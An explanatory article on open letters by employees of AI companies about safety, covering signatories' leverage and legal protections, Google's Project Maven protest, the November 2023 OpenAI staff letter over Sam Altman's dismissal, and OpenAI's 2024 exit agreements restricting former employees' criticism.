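# Open Letters by Employees of AI Companies on Safety

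## What a staff letter is and what gives it force

A staff letter is a statement that current or former employees of a company sign jointly and address to its leaders, a government or the public. Some groups publish their letter themselves; others circulate it inside the company until somebody leaks it. Since 2023, employees of frontier AI companies (firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models) have written several of these letters about the risks of AI. In November 2023, a letter from OpenAI's staff helped defeat the board that had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Later signatories asked for freedom to criticise their employers, for regulation, and for ways to control the pace of AI development. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote their own letter.

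Employees have other ways to object. An employee who resigns in protest usually acts alone and loses most of her influence over what the company does next. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means trying to change a bad situation rather than escape it. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied both ideas to six years of protest by AI researchers. A leak makes documents public, usually anonymously and without a demand. A formal whistleblower complaint reports particular conduct to a manager or an authority, often in confidence, and the law protects it partly because it goes to those recipients.

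Outside experts write open letters too. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons by the time Belfield wrote, but few of them could withhold labour from the governments that would have to agree on a ban. Outsiders have that kind of leverage only where the addressee needs them. In April 2018 fifty researchers vowed to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, over suspected weapons work, and the university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

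### Three sources of leverage

Leverage is the ability to cause harm, or withhold a benefit, that the letter's recipient cares about. People who sign a staff letter can have leverage because they can threaten to leave, because they know things outsiders don't, and because insiders are credible when they speak against their own interest.

The threat to leave has force because AI researchers are scarce. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and concluded that individual researchers had a lot of power. Belfield cites salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for AI specialists with little or no experience, and estimates of the worldwide talent pool that ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people. A dispute can badly hurt a company that cannot replace its researchers or operate with only a few of them. Staff can also withhold work without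 quitting. Silbermann, then a law student at Harvard, recounts that in early 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts.

The threat to resign is strongest when many people from the same teams make it together and another employer is ready to hire them. It weakens as universities train more specialists or layoffs make jobs harder to find. It also weakens when every rival follows the policy that the signatories object to, because they would face the same policy at a new employer. The threat puts little pressure on a government, which loses nothing directly when an engineer resigns.

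Inside knowledge counts for more with governments and the public. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped build a model can identify its risks. In mid-2025 the United States required few of the alternatives, such as safety tests before release or outside audits. But signatories can seldom publish what they know, so they have to ask readers to trust that the evidence exists. Working at the company doesn't guarantee inside knowledge, either. When about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter in August 2018 over a censored search engine for China, one of their complaints was that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. A signature from someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is better evidence about those abilities than one from someone in sales.

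A staff letter's credibility comes from what its signatories stand to lose. Warnings about a product from rivals or campaigners invite suspicion, but an employee who owns part of the company has less to gain from exaggerating when calling for rules that might reduce its value. The letter is less credible when a demand would also protect the signatories' own shares or burden their employer's competitors, or when a former employee who signed has since joined one of those competitors. Agreement among staff also matters. Belfield lists cohesion among the conditions under which expert groups persuade policymakers. If 5% of the staff sign, the company can point to the 95% who didn't, although they may have been afraid to sign rather than opposed to the letter.

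### Why nobody wants to sign first

If a letter succeeds, everyone who shared its aim benefits, including those who didn't sign, but only the signatories carry the risk. This is a collective-action problem, because each person may want the letter to succeed but prefer that colleagues sign it.

Each signatory's risk of dismissal falls as more people sign. If a company is willing to lose ten people over a letter, the risk is one in two with twenty signatories and one in a hundred with a thousand. Many people will therefore refuse to be among the first to sign, even if they would happily join once hundreds of others had.

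The people who draft and circulate a letter stay exposed however many sign it, though, because managers do not choose whom to punish at random. In 2022 employees of the rocket company SpaceX circulated an open letter criticising the public conduct of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The company dismissed eight people involved in writing and spreading it, according to the law firm Proskauer. At Google, some 20,000 people joined a walkout over sexual harassment in November 2018. Two of the organisers later reported retaliation, according to *Don't Be Evil* (Changfong-Hagen, 2021): the company demoted Claire Stapleton and told Meredith Whittaker to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay.

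Anonymous but verified signatures make it less risky to sign early. An organiser, or an outsider whom both staff and readers trust, checks that each signer works at the company, keeps the names private and publishes only a count or a description such as "current employee". The organiser can also hold back all the names until the list reaches an agreed length and then release them together, so that nobody has to be the first person named publicly.

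The method has drawbacks. A check through a work email address leaves a trace on the employer's servers, and a volunteer can lose the private list or a company's lawyers can demand it. Readers also have to trust whoever did the checking. And a person who hides her name risks less, so her signature is weaker evidence of how strongly she believes the warning. The organisers of the 2016 Never Again pledge, in which technology workers promised not to help build tools for human-rights abuses, chose public names for a related reason. Their page *About the pledge organizers* explains that they verified signatures by hand because unverified petitions are gestures that take little effort, and that people are more likely to keep a promise made in public. They also asked supporters not to press anyone to sign, since signatories could lose their jobs. Google and Amazon workers who opposed their employers'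 cloud contract with Israel instead published their letter anonymously, as *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) records. A letter can also include both kinds of signatory, with the named ones lending it credibility and the anonymous ones adding numbers.

### Equity, silence clauses and whistleblower law

A signatory can lose equity as well as her job. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, a share in the company's value that employees earn over several years. The part already earned is called vested equity. If the company is private, employees can't sell their equity on a stock exchange and usually wait for a tender offer, a sale to investors that the company arranges. A company that can cancel vested equity or exclude people from tender offers can therefore put financial pressure on employees even after they leave.

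Contracts add restrictions on speech. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information, sometimes including the existence of the agreement. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even truthfully. For example, an engineer who thinks her former employer is reckless may say so under a non-disclosure agreement alone, provided she doesn't reveal unpublished test results, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid the criticism even if she relied entirely on newspaper reports. Companies can put either term into the exit agreement they ask departing employees to sign, as OpenAI did until the terms became public in May 2024. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but Bullock and Arnold argue that the prospect of a lawsuit deters people even when the company would probably lose.

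Whistleblower law gives less help than its name suggests. It grew up around the employee who sees a crime and reports it, and legislators justified interfering with private contracts by the public's interest in enforcing the law. In California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, the main statute forbids employers to punish staff who report a violation of a law or regulation to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by a research institute on AI law, gives an example that falls outside it. A company's tests show that users can, with a little effort, get around a model's safeguards and obtain very effective help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, an employee who alerts the government has reported no violation, and the statute does not protect her. (California's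 SB 53 has since extended protection to reports of some catastrophic risks.)

Since 2016, a federal act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret, but only if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An open letter usually meets neither condition, because it is public and the danger it describes often involves no breach of law.

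### Concerted activity

American labour law offers a different kind of protection, which at first sight suits staff letters better. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, reproduced in the United States Code's *Right of employees as to organization, collective bargaining, etc* (2023), gives employees, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining "or other mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, lists circulating a petition and going jointly to the media as examples on its *Concerted activity* page. An employer breaks the law if it knows that staff acted together for mutual aid or protection and punishes them for it, and the board can order it to take them back and make up their lost pay.

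The Act's definition of "employee" excludes supervisors, meaning anyone with authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or responsibly direct other workers, if using that authority takes independent judgment. A researcher who leads a team may well count as a supervisor, and her signature is often the one outsiders notice.

A larger doubt is whether section 7 protects a letter about public safety. In *Eastex* (1978) the Supreme Court read it to cover appeals to legislators, but only where workers seek to protect their interests as employees. A warning that a product endangers the public may not qualify. Changfong-Hagen traces the problem to *Jefferson Standard* (1953). A broadcaster had dismissed ten technicians for handing out leaflets about the poor quality of its television programmes, and the Court upheld the dismissals as a response to disloyalty.

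The closest case to a safety letter involves school bus drivers in Belchertown, Massachusetts, who wrote to their school district in 2003 to oppose a low bid from a company called Five Star. The company won the contract and then refused to hire eleven of the drivers because of their letters. The labor board sided with six, whose letters dealt mainly with pay and working conditions. It rejected the other five drivers' claims, some because their letters were mainly about matters such as the safety of the children. The First Circuit left that distinction in place in *Transportation Div., et al v. NLRB* (2008). Passing remarks about child safety did not disqualify the six from protection.

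Under the ruling, signatories at AI companies who write only about catastrophe are in a weaker position than those who tie a public danger to their own treatment at work, for instance by asking for protection from retaliation when they raise it. Silbermann considered protests over business ethics "almost certainly" outside the Act. Google's lawyers have argued that staff have no legal right to protest the company's choice of clients, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The labor board found in 2021 that Amazon had illegally retaliated against two designers who had criticised its climate record, but they had also spoken up for the safety of its warehouse workers, so the case does not settle whether climate criticism alone is protected. The board also tends to read section 7 more broadly under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones.

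Even a stronger claim may never be decided. The SpaceX employees had asked the company to reaffirm its harassment policies, an ordinary workplace demand, and the board's staff issued a complaint on their behalf in January 2024. A federal appeals court upheld orders halting the case in August 2025. The board dropped it in February 2026 because another agency had concluded that SpaceX is covered by the labour law for railways and airlines. By then, Proskauer notes, the eight employees had waited more than three years, and no tribunal had ruled on whether the company could dismiss them over a letter.

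### Project Maven, 2018

Because the law is so uncertain, staff have had to rely on leverage, and later organisers looked back to Google's employees as a precedent. In March 2018 those employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. In April more than 3,100 of them signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the number at about 4,000. The signatories made a business case as well as a moral one, warning that the work could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*).

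About a dozen employees resigned. On June 1 Google's leaders told staff that they would not renew the contract. Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). This is good evidence that the protest as a whole moved the company, but it doesn't show how much the letter contributed, because there were also resignations and heavy press coverage.

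Google also conceded less than is often assumed. It kept working on Maven until March 2019 and, as The Intercept (2018) reported, made no promise that day to refuse other military AI contracts. Later in June it did pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. But when it handed over the Maven work in 2019, its ordinary cloud services continued to support part of the project, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its website.

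In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the total later reached about a thousand. Google went ahead. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff once used to organise. Some employees did not know the letter existed.

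Refusing had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms. Only Anthropic had declined, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

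## November 2023: OpenAI's staff threaten to leave unless the board resigns

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the company's board resigned, and within two days they had most of what they wanted. The signatories wanted to overturn a decision by a board that OpenAI's founders had created to put safety ahead of profit. Unlike later letters by staff at AI companies, theirs did not warn of any danger from AI models. People have disagreed ever since about whether the staff's success was a setback for safety.

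### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, thought that AI might become the most dangerous invention in history and need an unusual kind of organisation. The board had a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. The official mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

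Donations could not pay for the computers that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and give employees a share of future profits. The nonprofit's directors kept control of it. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not elect or replace the directors. These investors included Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion and supplied the computing power. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. But the directors did not run the company from day to day, and they relied on Altman and his executives to tell them what it was doing.

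By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora) and Helen Toner (a policy researcher at Georgetown University). Sutskever was by then also OpenAI's chief scientist. He said under oath in 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the request of the independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

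### From the dismissal to the letter

The board voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. It announced the decision on Friday. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company the same day. The news surprised the staff and Microsoft.

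The directors then refused to explain themselves even to OpenAI's executives. At one meeting, Murati and others said the whole executive team would quit unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within thirty minutes. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with the company's finances, business, safety or security practices, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*.

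Over the weekend Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday Murati told a director she planned to rehire them both. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Soon afterwards Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

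The staff letter became public on Monday morning, 20 November. The journalist Kara Swisher reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati signed, although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal four days earlier and was still on the board, but he also signed the letter demanding its resignation. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", he wrote on X.

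### What the signatories wanted

They demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft group, and would do so "imminently". They said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

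The signatories wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman had jeopardised their work and "undermined our mission and company". In the passages quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly asked for specific facts and received no written evidence. The leaders had proposed that the directors step down in favour of a qualified board, as the most stable outcome for the mission, the staff and the public. Instead, the board had replaced its own interim chief executive within two days. The signatories implied that a board that could not manage a change of leadership could not be trusted to oversee a dangerous technology.

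They also accused the directors of telling executives that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", a line quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever later confirmed under oath that Toner had said something similar. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would violate the mission, and she had disagreed.

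Toner had a point about the structure. The nonprofit existed to make AGI go well for humanity, and in some circumstances closing the company might serve that purpose better than keeping it open. If the directors could never accept the company's destruction, anyone able to threaten it could overrule them. But the directors had not told the staff what danger would justify destroying the company, so an employee who heard Toner's remark had good reason to think the board was being reckless with her work. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

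### A second letter, and Altman's return

The board did not give in on Monday. The Irish Times reported that the directors were ready to test whether employees would really leave. Talks with Altman reopened on Tuesday.

A different letter to the board appeared the same day, signed only "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees". Shear had promised an investigation into the process that led to Altman's dismissal. The writers asked him to widen it to cover Altman's conduct since August 2018, when they said OpenAI had begun turning into a profit-seeking company. They also wanted the board to invite private statements from people who had resigned, lost their jobs or gone on medical leave in that period, and to protect their identities. They alleged a pattern of deceit and manipulation by Altman and Brockman, and claimed that about half the staff had left between January 2018 and July 2020. They wrote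 that current employees stayed loyal partly from fear and partly because of their profit participation units, OpenAI's form of equity.

Musk posted a link to the letter and called its concerns worth investigating. Gizmodo, which printed the full text, found no evidence that it was genuine and warned that it might be a hoax. The authors did not give their names or say how many people had signed, and no trusted outsider had checked who they were. The allegations are therefore weak evidence about Altman. Even if the letter was real, its authors had already left OpenAI, so they could not threaten to quit.

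Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had demanded that every director go. Bret Taylor, one of the two people the signatories had suggested, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Will Hurd, the other person they had suggested, did not get a seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not initially return to the board. Both sides also agreed to an investigation.

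### What the board would have had left

A mass resignation would have left the board in formal control of the nonprofit and the company beneath it, including its trained models, code and contracts. But only 23 employees had not signed, and a group that small could hardly have kept ChatGPT running for long or trained a successor to it. The company also relied on Microsoft for computing power. Customers were already asking Anthropic and Cohere, another AI company, about alternatives. Some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, although the threat seemed partly meant to pressure the board.

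Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft, by contrast, would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. "It all just doesn't disappear", he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

The threat mattered more to a board concerned with safety than to one concerned with money. If the staff moved, many of the world's most capable AI researchers would work for a listed company whose directors answered to shareholders, and OpenAI's board would have no control over what they built. Resigning was therefore the better choice by the directors' own standards, unless they expected most signatories to stay anyway or believed that breaking up the team would slow AI development enough to justify losing that control.

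The directors looked for an alternative on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, speaking to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea but the other directors were much more supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has denied arranging the call and disputes that her colleagues favoured a merger. The talks collapsed quickly. A merger might have given OpenAI new managers, and perhaps new researchers, but it would not have stopped existing staff from leaving.

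### What signing cost an employee

Employees who sign a letter against their employer usually risk their jobs, but Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff new ones. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who quit. Once most of the company had signed, the directors could not punish signatories by firing them, because OpenAI would then have lost the same people who were threatening to leave. The managers who would normally enforce discipline had also signed.

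Leaving would have cost OpenAI's employees much more than threatening to leave. A tender offer for their shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued the company at $86 billion. It was due to end at the beginning of December, and no money had been wired yet. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. In the week before his dismissal, sellers had also offered blocks of OpenAI shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion, but that market dried up on Friday, the day he was dismissed.

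For example, an employee whose units were worth $2 million at the tender price could expect to sell at least some of them within weeks if Altman returned. If he didn't and the staff carried out their threat to leave, her units might be worth nothing. According to Business Insider reporting summarised by Wccftech, Microsoft had agreed to match salaries, but only verbally, and one OpenAI employee thought Microsoft was unlikely to make up for lost equity as well.

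The staff's threat to leave was partly a bluff. "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", a former employee said afterwards, as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Several employees did not want to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic.

But it would have been dangerous for the board to treat the threat as a bluff, because the value of each employee's equity depended on what the others did. An employee who expected most of her colleagues to leave could not save her equity by staying, and would have been better off taking a salary at Microsoft. Every colleague could reason the same way, so a mass departure could have happened even though almost nobody wanted it.

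Microsoft's offer wasn't entirely firm either, though it only had to be plausible for a few days. GeekWire described the announcement more as a way to secure the company's relationship with Altman and reassure Wall Street than as a definite plan. "We wanted to hang on to the band", Nadella testified. He said he had feared a mass exit and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk.

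### Why people signed

Money was one motive. An employee told Business Insider in December 2023 that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put its investment on hold and suggested that staff would receive their payouts only if Altman came back, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026, excerpted on Readwise. This gave Thrive, an investor with no power over the board, a way to influence the directors through the employees.

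Employees also faced social pressure. Farrow and Marantz report that some people who hesitated to sign received imploring calls and messages from colleagues, and some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressured. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Altman has claimed that he was at first going to accept his dismissal and that others fought back. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the New Yorker article, thezvi observes that the article's reporting differs from this account.

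Employees usually fear being the first to sign an open letter, but by Monday afternoon they were probably more afraid of not signing. If Altman returned, he would be managing the 23 people whose names were missing from the letter asking for him back. No source shows that he or anyone else used the list to single out people who had not signed, but employees could still have worried about it. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of support for him than the first few hundred.

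Others signed because they cared about safety. SarkariForms reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, told the jury in Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that she had feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to focus on AI safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Her signature should not be read as a rejection of the board's concerns.

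Sutskever gave a similar reason for his reversal. After Microsoft offered to hire everyone and most employees threatened to quit, he supported reinstating Altman because, he said, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026). He also had equity at stake, although he has testified that he was not worried about it at the time. His holding was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

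In the same testimony he stood by his memo. He confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying, and said such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. So at least one signatory asked for Altman back while still believing the board had been right about him.

Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react. The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever corrected this under oath, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. The directors seem to have made no plan for winning the staff over, and the secrecy that kept Altman from stopping the vote also left nobody at the company ready to defend it.

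### Did the employees defeat the board?

Sutskever's testimony is the most direct evidence that the threat changed a director's mind, but it doesn't fully explain the outcome. Once Altman and Brockman had gone, the board had four members. The other three could still outvote Sutskever, and they held out even after 747 people had signed the letter.

The directors were also under pressure from others. Venture capitalists were exploring legal action, and one person at a fund told reporters on Monday that it might come the next day. Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to pressure her into reversing her decision. Microsoft indicated that it would accept Altman's return if the directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent a repeat. No director has publicly said how much each of these pressures influenced the final decision.

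The employees and the investors also needed each other. If the staff hadn't threatened to leave, Microsoft would have hired two executives and a few of their colleagues, and the board could have rebuilt the company around Shear. Many of the staff might have stayed if Microsoft hadn't offered to hire them all, because they would have had to scatter among several employers. The episode shows that researchers can make formal control of an AI company almost worthless by leaving together. But these employees wanted the same thing as their managers and investors, including Microsoft, which could afford to hire them all. Employees who want their company to slow down can't expect its largest investor to guarantee them jobs.

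### Was the board acting on safety?

The directors who dismissed Altman have mostly not given AI safety as the reason, although the usual account is that they were worried about dangerous AI and thought he was moving too fast. The board's announcement was about candour. Shear wrote on X that he had checked the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust, not AI safety, and that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

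She gave much the same account at the 2026 trial. She testified that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight, complaints from senior staff and repeated crises. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and told the jury that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", California Insider reported.

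The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The first conclusion agrees with what Toner had already said. The second deserves less weight, because OpenAI published only a summary of the review and the directors who commissioned it held their seats under the settlement that brought Altman back.

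People with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg in November 2023 that Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how fast to develop AI and how to reduce its potential harms. The board found Shear appealing partly because he had acknowledged AI's dangers in the past.

One complaint in Sutskever's memo involved OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. According to Musk's lawyers, Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without such a review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If that is true, he misled colleagues about the kind of decision the nonprofit's directors were there to oversee. However, Sutskever conceded in 2025 that he had only Murati's word for this part of the memo, had not spoken to the other people involved, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also said the process that led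 to Altman's dismissal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

In 2026, a jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in Musk's lawsuit, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. Musk had sued over the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

The evidence supports the claim that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought they could no longer rely on what he told them, and without reliable information they could not oversee safety or anything else. It does not support the broader claim that they dismissed him to stop a dangerous model or slow down research. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

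The staff's victory therefore weakened safety oversight, even though few signatories intended to oppose safety. The directors' one strong power over OpenAI was that they could remove its chief executive whatever investors thought. When they used it, they explained their decision badly and lost their seats. Any later board would know that dismissing Altman could drive away the company's staff. Campbell, who had signed to keep OpenAI together, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

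## May 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements come to light and are withdrawn

In May 2024 the public learned why so few former OpenAI employees were criticising the company, even though it could no longer dismiss them for signing a staff letter. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatening the equity of anyone who refused. The threat to equity dated from 2019, so it was already in place when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. It may be one reason the "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees" who wrote to the board that month withheld their names, although it doesn't show that their letter was genuine.

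### How the agreement worked

A line in OpenAI's paperwork for new employees required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their profit participation units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, and employees seem to have given the line little thought.

The incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity, which Altman signed on 10 April 2023, gave the company wider powers. They repeated the sixty-day rule and also allowed the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it had dismissed. The company had the same discretion over who could sell in a tender offer, so it could let former employees keep their units but never let them sell.

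A departing employee then received a termination letter that required her to sign a release within sixty days "in order to retain such Units". The release went much further than a promise not to sue. As the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, it forbade her to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. In return, she received only the right to keep equity she had already earned, and she could still lose it if she later broke her promise.

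Because of the secrecy clause, employees could not learn about the terms from colleagues who had left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that OpenAI had prevented hundreds of people from criticising it, and noted that many current employees did not know this.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign the exit documents, rather than sixty. When one former employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks. A representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book". But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

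Most people gave in and signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him in new documents that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". The company could then truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, even though he had no way to sell his units.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

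Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 because, he wrote, he had lost confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the release. He found it hard to value the equity he was giving up, but guessed it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Suppose a family in that position owned $1 million in total, $850,000 of it in OpenAI units. If the employee refused to sign, he would expect to lose the units and be left with $150,000. If he signed, he would keep the units, but their value would be only on paper. To turn them into cash, he would have to wait for a tender offer, avoid criticizing the company in the meantime, and hope that it let him take part.

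The benefit of refusing was much vaguer. Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. Refusing also didn't free him from the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. His position resembled that of the first person to sign an open letter, though he had more money at stake than most first signatories.

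Because Kokotajlo had refused to sign, he had never agreed to keep the exit terms secret, and he could confirm publicly that leaving without signing meant giving up a large sum. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people didn't sign, which would mean Kokotajlo kept his. But he expected to lose it when he refused, which is strong evidence that his worries about OpenAI were sincere, though not that they were correct.

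### The week of the exposure

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May, a few days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Outsiders were wondering why so few former employees would talk about the company, and the exit agreement was one explanation.

After publication, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

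Altman apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said the company had never used it, and promised that it never would. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

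On 22 May Vox published the documents. The names of Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president for people, were on the termination letter that made vested units depend on a release. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. One version with the old terms dated from 29 April, probably after Kwon's team had noticed the problem. All three signatures on the incorporation documents were Altman's. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into them without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

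That day, the company told current employees that it was changing its exit process. On 23 May, it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Altman's signatures on the incorporation documents make his claim of ignorance harder to believe, but they don't disprove it. He may have signed the long documents without reading every clause, and they did not show how staff were using those powers against people who left. Lightcap and Kwon are in a weaker position because they signed the exit papers themselves.

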